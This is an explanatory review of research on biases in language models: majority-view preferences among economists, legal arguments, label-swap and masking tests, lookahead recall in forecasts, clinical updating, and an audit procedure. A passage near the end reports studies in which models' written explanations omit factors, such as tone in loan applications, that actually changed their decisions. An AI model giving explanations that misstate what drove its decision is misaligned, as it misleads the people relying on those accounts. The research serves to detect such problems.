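Post-training may help explain the differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on pro-market results, and the most recent models in the study generally had smaller gaps than the older ones. But the companies may also have changed their pretraining data. An experiment like the one that trained copies of Llama on state-scripted news could separate the two causes.

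### Do models favour the majority of economists?

A pro-intervention lean is different from a preference for conventional views, because the majority view on a given question may support or oppose intervention. The most direct evidence on majority views comes from *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026). They put 885 propositions to 15 models. Panels of leading academic economists had already voted on these propositions, with answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

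The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, and did worse when the economists were divided. They also agreed with each other much more than the economists did. Two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the propositions on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most divisive third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%.

The models agreed with each other partly because they used less of the scale. They almost never chose "strongly agree", which made up 13.1% of the economists' responses. Correlations between votes are less sensitive to this difference, and they were also higher for pairs of models (0.65) than for pairs of economists (0.37). As with the choice of scientific papers, consulting several models adds less variety than consulting several people.

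All 15 models were less likely to match an economist who reported high confidence. Gürdal and Torul explain that the most confident economists tend to hold minority positions. This shows that the models' answers are closer to the majority view, but it doesn't show that the majority was wrong or that the models gave its view too much weight.

The evidence on particular schools is mixed. Ten of the 15 models matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, which are known for market-oriented views, more often than those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. The differences were small, at about two percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on questions that divide the two traditions, the written reasons given by 14 models were closer to those of a simulated Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, than to those of a simulated John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated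 both economists, so this result depends on how well it imitates them.

These panels also provide little evidence about minority schools, because most of their members are mainstream economists. Evidence on heterodox economics, meaning schools outside the mainstream, is limited. *Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT* asked economists in Brazil to judge policy recommendations from ChatGPT. The more heterodox they said they were, the more heterodox they tended to find the advice, and the same pattern held for orthodoxy, so the ratings may reflect the economists' own positions more than the model's.

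### Constitutional arguments

There is even less evidence on constitutional interpretation. In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) gave GPT-4 the facts of 17 cases that Italy's Constitutional Court decided between 1975 and 2023. The cases concerned subjects such as assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and the end of life. GPT-4 stated its own position on each case five times.

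The researchers then measured how far GPT-4's arguments were from those of the applicant, who challenged the law; the State, which usually defended it; and the Court. They used a program that turns each argument into a list of numbers and places similar legal positions close together. The average distance was about 0.2 from the applicant, 0.4 from the Court and 0.65 from the State. GPT-4 was therefore closest to the party that usually took the most progressive position. If it had simply favoured the official view, it should have been closest to the Court or the State.

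The prompt may explain some of this, because even the shortened version of each case included the constitutional question as the applicant's side had posed it, which could have drawn GPT-4 towards that side's arguments. The study covers one old model and a few contentious subjects, and it did not test what caused the result. It also did not compare schools of interpretation, such as originalism, which reads a constitution according to its meaning when it was adopted, so it cannot show whether models favour the school that most judges or scholars follow.

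### Reporting a consensus or giving it too much weight

A model can report the majority view without being biased towards it. Suppose 70% of economists think a tariff will raise prices and 30% doubt it. If a user asks what economists think, the model should report the majority view and mention the doubters, because leaving them out would overstate the consensus. The model makes a different mistake if the user supplies good evidence about a particular tariff and it still answers from the general view.

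The models Gürdal and Torul tested had to choose one answer, so they could not report a split in the vote. They could express doubt by stating lower confidence, but their confidence averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence considerably when the economists were divided. Grok 4.1 hardly did, and its confidence averaged 8.4 although it matched the most common answer only 45% of the time.

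The earlier benchmark study tested something close to the tariff mistake, using one previous finding instead of a general consensus. The models predicted a study's result with and without seeing the result of a related study from another setting. Seeing the related result raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% when the two results agreed, but lowered it from 55.8% to 44.3% when they differed. Over all 415 pairs, accuracy stayed at about 75%. Three economists also answered ten of these questions each. When the results differed, they scored 47.2% and the commercial models scored 36.3%, but the sample is too small to show that economists are generally better at judging when a finding applies elsewhere.

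## Tests that separate a learned preference from a reading of the evidence

When a model predicts the wrong result for an economic study, it may have relied on a general expectation from its training, or it may have misread the description in the prompt. A single answer rarely shows which, so researchers change one part of the task, keep the rest the same and see whether the answer changes. The table compares the main versions of this method with the simpler approach of asking the model for its reasons.

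| Test | What the researcher changes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap | Which item has which name | That the name affects the choice | Whether the name deserves some weight |
| Blinding | Hides names, dates or venues | How the model judges what remains | Whether the model recognised the item anyway |
| Supplying missing information | Adds facts to the prompt | That these facts change the judgement | Whether the model lacked the facts or failed to use them |
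| Invented entities | Uses names with no history | Whether the style of a name is enough to affect the answer | How the model treats real names |
| Changing the stated prior | An earlier estimate or base rate in the prompt | How much weight the model gives that number | How strong the model's own learned prior is |
| Changing the training data | The text or examples a model learns from | That such data can cause a preference | Whether they caused it in a commercial model |
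| Asking for reasons | Nothing | How the model justifies its answer | What produced the answer |

Comparing a model's choices with random ones, as in the study of papers on knowledge distillation, shows how strong a preference is but not what causes it.

### A worked label swap

Suppose an editor asks a model to choose the better of two reports, X and Y. One has a familiar publisher's name and the other an unfamiliar one. The model chooses X 80% of the time when X has the familiar name, and 50% of the time when the editor swaps the names. After the swap, the familiar name is on Y, which wins the other 50%. With equal numbers of trials:

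- The familiar name wins (80 + 50) / 2 = 65% of the choices and the unfamiliar one 35%, a label effect of 30 points.
- Report X wins (80 + 50) / 2 = 65% of the choices and Y 35%, a content effect of 30 points.

The two effects happen to be equal in this example. If X had won 70% of the time under the unfamiliar name, the label effect would be 10 points and the content effect 50. Without the swap, the editor would have seen only the 80% and might have attributed all of it to the quality of X.

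The test also needs many trials. With 20 for each arrangement of the names, the margin of error on the 30-point label effect is about 28 points either way, and with 200 it is about nine. Each report should come first in half the trials, to cancel any preference for position. Repeated trials with one pair of reports show only how the model treats that pair, so an audit needs many pairs.

A label has the most effect on choices when the items are close in quality. In the example, the odds for X are 4 to 1 when it has the familiar name and 1 to 1 when Y has it. These figures fit a model for which X's content doubles its odds and the familiar name either doubles them again (2 × 2 = 4) or, when placed on Y, halves them (2 ÷ 2 = 1). If X's content multiplied its odds by 50 instead, swapping the names would reduce its share of the choices only from 99% to 96%. A test with closely matched items is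 therefore good at detecting a label effect, but it overstates how often the label will change a decision when the items differ more.

### When a name deserves weight

A label effect is an error only if the model gives the label more weight than the label's reliability justifies. If the model's choice rates reflect the odds it gives each report of being more accurate, the familiar name in the example doubles those odds. That is the right weight if, among pairs of reports that look equally good, the familiar publisher's report proves more accurate two times out of three. If it proves more accurate 55% of the time, the name should get less weight than the model gives it, and if only half the time, none. The editor needs a record of the publishers' past errors to find out which is true, because another label swap would only measure the same effect again.

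Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that names can carry useful information when they masked company documents. They had GPT-4o mini read 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, and estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. The model also read two masked versions of each transcript. In one, placeholders replaced names, numbers, dates and places. In the other, a language model masked the details and reworded the text if the company was still recognisable.

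The estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades best. A company whose estimate was one standard deviation higher was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For the two masked versions, the increases were 4.7 and 4.9 points. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data is unlikely to have included the downgrades.

The researchers give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked. The masking removed financial figures as well as names, so the study does not show how much of the information loss came from names alone. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered part of the lost information.

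### Recognising a hidden name

Masking can remove useful information and still fail to hide a company's identity. In a test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly named the company for 67% of the transcripts with placeholders and 9% of those that a language model had masked.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found a similar problem with masked news. Commercial models picked the right company from four of similar size in the same sector 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing without reading the news. A researcher who finds a preference in a masked test should therefore check whether the model can identify the items before attributing the preference to their content. Recognising a company does not necessarily change a model's judgement of it, however, and in this study restoring the names did not improve one model's forecasts.

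### Adding facts and inventing names

Supplying a missing fact, as Song and colleagues did with prices, tests whether that fact is enough to remove a preference. It does not show whether the model had already learned the fact, and the same limit applies to the Chinese news in the forecasting study.

Adding a fact to a prompt can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the fact. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a patient's findings one at a time. At the same point in each case, they inserted either a repeat of an earlier finding or irrelevant text. Neither added diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. A researcher who adds a price or a guideline should therefore also test a similar amount of irrelevant text.

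Tests with invented entities, such as the made-up Chinese companies in the same study, exclude the influence of anything a model has learned about a particular name. They show whether the style of a name is enough to cause a preference, but they cannot rule out a preference for or against real companies.

### Recall mistaken for forecasting

Later outcomes are an unreliable test of a model's judgement if its training data describes them. A model that seems to forecast a share price from a headline may be recalling what happened next. Such recall could also make a model look better at judging famous companies than obscure ones, because more people wrote about what happened to the famous ones.

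Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that estimates how likely it is that a model learned an outcome during training, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate when that estimate is higher. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and this description follows the June 2026 revision.

Their example is Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. They told it to answer "unknown" if it did not remember. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

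The recall score is the total probability of the two definite answers:

recall score = P(up) + P(down)

For Kodak the score is almost 1, whereas a model with no memory of the day should answer "unknown" and score close to 0. The score measures only how readily the model commits to an answer, so the researchers also checked whether its answers were right. Over the whole period, the answers predicted actual returns even though the prompt contained no news, which is good evidence that the model remembered some of those returns.

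In a separate prompt, the model read a headline and judged whether the news was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The researchers then fitted this equation to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023:

next-day return = a · forecast + b · recall + c · (forecast × recall) + other factors

If c is positive, the forecasts are more closely related to actual returns when the recall score is high. Without the recall terms, each step up in the forecast went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When the recall terms were added, a was 0.141 and c was 0.162, so each step up went with a 0.14% higher return when the recall score was 0 and a 0.30% higher return when it was 1. The results were similar but weaker when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment.

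The recall score averaged 0.88 for 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy news coverage, and almost zero for 2024, after the model's training data ended. It had already fallen to 0.016 for 2023, according to the team's conference slides, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), although the model's stated cutoff was December 2023. A model may therefore remember little about the last months before its stated cutoff.

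The evidence that the model used its memories in the forecasts is less conclusive than the evidence that it had them. Days with heavy coverage also tend to have large price changes, so correct forecasts on those days would come with larger returns even if the model remembered nothing. The researchers found no effect of recall on accuracy in 2024, but every recall score was close to zero, which left almost no variation from which to estimate an effect. The Kodak example is also inconclusive, because the headline said that the shares had already tripled, and a model could call that good news without remembering what happened the following day.

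Telling a model to use only information from before a certain date does not reliably stop it from recalling later events. Choosing outcomes that the model cannot have read about is safer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting forecasts of official economic figures before their release. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) instead compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training data covered. If GPT-4o's advantage appears only in that period, recall is a likely explanation.

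### An earlier estimate with the same patient data

Three medical studies from 2026 tested how earlier estimates and new evidence affect a model's judgement. Together they help show whether models rely too much or too little on their priors.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) reports how a model responds to seeing an earlier estimate of a patient's risk. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours at up to four points in the patient's first day.

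The researchers kept the patient's measurements the same but set the earlier estimate in the prompt to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. When they repeated the test on a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

Whether a 26-point shift is too large depends on what the earlier number represents. If it were the base rate among similar patients, the shift would usually be too small. For a patient whose measurements favoured ventilation by 3 to 1, raising the base rate from 10% to 90% should raise the estimate from 25% to 96%, a shift of 71 points. But the prompt presented the number as a previous assessment of the same patient. The model's summary of the patient already covered the past 24 hours, including the measurements such an assessment would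 use. The number added almost no new information, so a shift of 26 points was too large.

Genuine earlier estimates also tended to increase error. When researchers gave Qwen3-8B its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46.2% of cases and shrank in 30.3%. Average error rose in all eight models tested this way, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly reduced the estimate's influence but slightly increased the average error.

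The model still responded to new evidence. With the earlier estimate held fixed, much worse breathing measurements raised its new estimate by 45.2 points, and much better ones lowered it by 25.6. However, the tests that fixed either the earlier estimate or the evidence used only Qwen3-8B, which was hardly better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. A model with better medical judgement might rely less on an earlier estimate.

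### Weak and strong misleading findings

Feng and colleagues' September study used 1,050 published cases, each with ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, a model could wait for the next one or give a final diagnosis. Three other language models had agreed on the point at which the findings ruled out every diagnosis except the correct one.

For 318 of the cases, the researchers wrote a weak and a strong piece of misleading evidence for the same wrong diagnosis. They matched the two in type and format and inserted them at the same point. When they inserted the evidence early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one, depending on the model. Models still gave the wrong diagnosis a higher probability after all the real findings had been presented. Misleading evidence also affected them when it came after the real findings were already sufficient.

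Stronger evidence should have more effect, so the drop in accuracy alone does not show that the models reasoned badly. A doctor given a misleading test result might make the same mistake. The lasting effect is more worrying because the real findings had ruled out the wrong diagnosis. But a new contradictory finding can be a good reason to reconsider, and the study did not test how far doctors would change their minds.

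Many errors came from answering too soon. Giving a diagnosis ended the case, so a model that answered early never saw the later findings. In the original cases, which had no misleading evidence, Qwen3-8B answered before the findings were sufficient 99.1% of the time. When the researchers made each of the nine models wait on the cases it had answered early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. The models therefore had enough medical knowledge to diagnose many of these patients once they had the evidence. Turning on a reasoning mode made early answers more common in all seven models tested with it.

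### Trial reports about bowling balls

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (January 2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested whether models would abandon well-founded knowledge when the evidence in the prompt contradicted it. They took 203 questions about medical treatments, each with reports of randomised trials and an answer from an expert review. In both the question and the reports, they replaced the treatment's name with an invented word, another real treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They left the reported results unchanged.

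Without the trial reports, the nine models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about a replacement than about the original treatment. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment, whatever the replacement was. A prompt that encouraged scepticism made little difference. Even with that prompt, replacing the treatment raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. In one response, where the replacement was a ladder, the model planned how to compare the "ladder" group's results with the standard group's and did not mention that a ladder was an odd treatment.

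A model can reasonably follow the reports about an invented word, because the word could be the name of a new drug. Using invented names also works as a form of blinding. The models reached similar conclusions without the familiar drug names, so their answers must have depended mainly on the reports.

A careful reader would question the reports about a bowling ball, but the models rarely warned that something was wrong. The prompt asked what the given studies showed, and a model can summarise a study accurately without believing it, so the results do not show that a model would recommend mustard gas to a patient.

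### Too firm or too easily abandoned

The three studies give more evidence that models rely too much on the prompt than that they rely too much on what they learned in training. An uninformative number shifted Qwen3-8B's risk estimates, misleading findings had lasting effects, and trial reports overrode common sense. But none measured how far a prior learned from the frequency of diseases in text would persist despite good evidence about a patient.

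In the finance study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, models often kept a preference if even one argument supported it. The trial reports in Mo's main tests faced no opposing evidence, but that may not fully explain the difference. In a follow-up with two small models, Mo's team added either a warning about implausible or dangerous evidence, or the answer the model had given without the reports. The models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to follow the reports. However, neither addition was a competing trial. A closer comparison would add one conflicting report to Mo's questions, or give a model patient findings that mostly favour a rare disease but include one that fits a common disease.

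### Changing what the model learns

The tests described so far leave the model's training unchanged, so they can show what affects an answer but not how the model acquired the preference. Training copies of a model on different text can show directly whether the text produces a preference, as when training on state-scripted news made Llama more favourable to China. The result applies to the model, text and training stage in the experiment, and a commercial model may have acquired the same preference in another way.

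Cost is the main obstacle to these tests. Gao's slides list several models trained only on text from before a chosen date, which prevents them from recalling later events. The largest has 4 billion parameters, and the team considers such models useful for simple tasks but limited compared with leading models. A preference in a small model may also be weaker or stronger than in a large one, as the experiments on knowledge overshadowing found.

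### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it chose an answer would be much easier than running the other tests, but it cannot replace them. The explanation is useful only if it is faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if, and only if, that factor changed the decision. To check this, a researcher has to change the factor and see whether the decision changes.

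In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. In one task, seven models approved or rejected 2,500 invented loan applications. Another model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, for example one in formal language and one in informal. If tone had no effect, about as many applications should be approved only in the formal version as only in the informal one.

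Two of Google's Gemma models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more applications in the formal versions. When the decision differed between versions, the models cited tone as a reason no more than 30% of the time, the researchers' limit for calling a factor unstated. The study also set a stricter standard of proof when it tested more factors, because if enough are tested, some will seem to matter by chance. A lender might still argue that formal language shows care, and the researchers leave it to the user to decide whether a factor is legitimate.

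Explanations do contain some information, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its decision on a similar case. They measured the benefit as

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.25. The gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models tested. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

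*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision, and that both the decision and the explanation can vary when a user repeats the same prompt.

It is more useful to ask the model what change to the case would have led to a different answer, because the user can make that change and check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models suggested changes that were more likely to alter their decisions. Prompting the models to build the change around a rationale made their explanations closer to human ones but less faithful, so a convincing explanation is not necessarily accurate.

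### A procedure without access to the training data

A professional who uses a model for repeated decisions can combine these tests in an afternoon. For example, a buyer could use them to check whether a model favours well-known suppliers.

1. Decide what would count as an error before looking at any answers. The standard might be a local rule, a base rate or the suppliers' record of late deliveries.
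2. Collect at least a few dozen past choices, including some between close competitors. Put each to the model in a new conversation, so that its earlier answers cannot influence it, and vary the order of the options.
3. Swap the suppliers' names and calculate the label effect. Then hide the names, and ask the model to guess them to see whether the hiding worked.
4. If the names matter, restore them and add the facts they might stand in for, such as prices, delivery times and guarantees. Repeat the test with irrelevant text of similar length.
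5. Compare any remaining label effect with the suppliers' actual records. If the well-known suppliers have not performed better than equally good-looking competitors, hide the names in future.
6. To check the model's accuracy, use decisions whose outcomes became known after its training data ended, and turn off web search.
7. Ask what would have changed the model's choice in a few important cases, then make that change and run the case again.

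The buyer should repeat the label swap whenever the provider updates the model, because post-training can change a preference even if the pretraining corpus stays the same.
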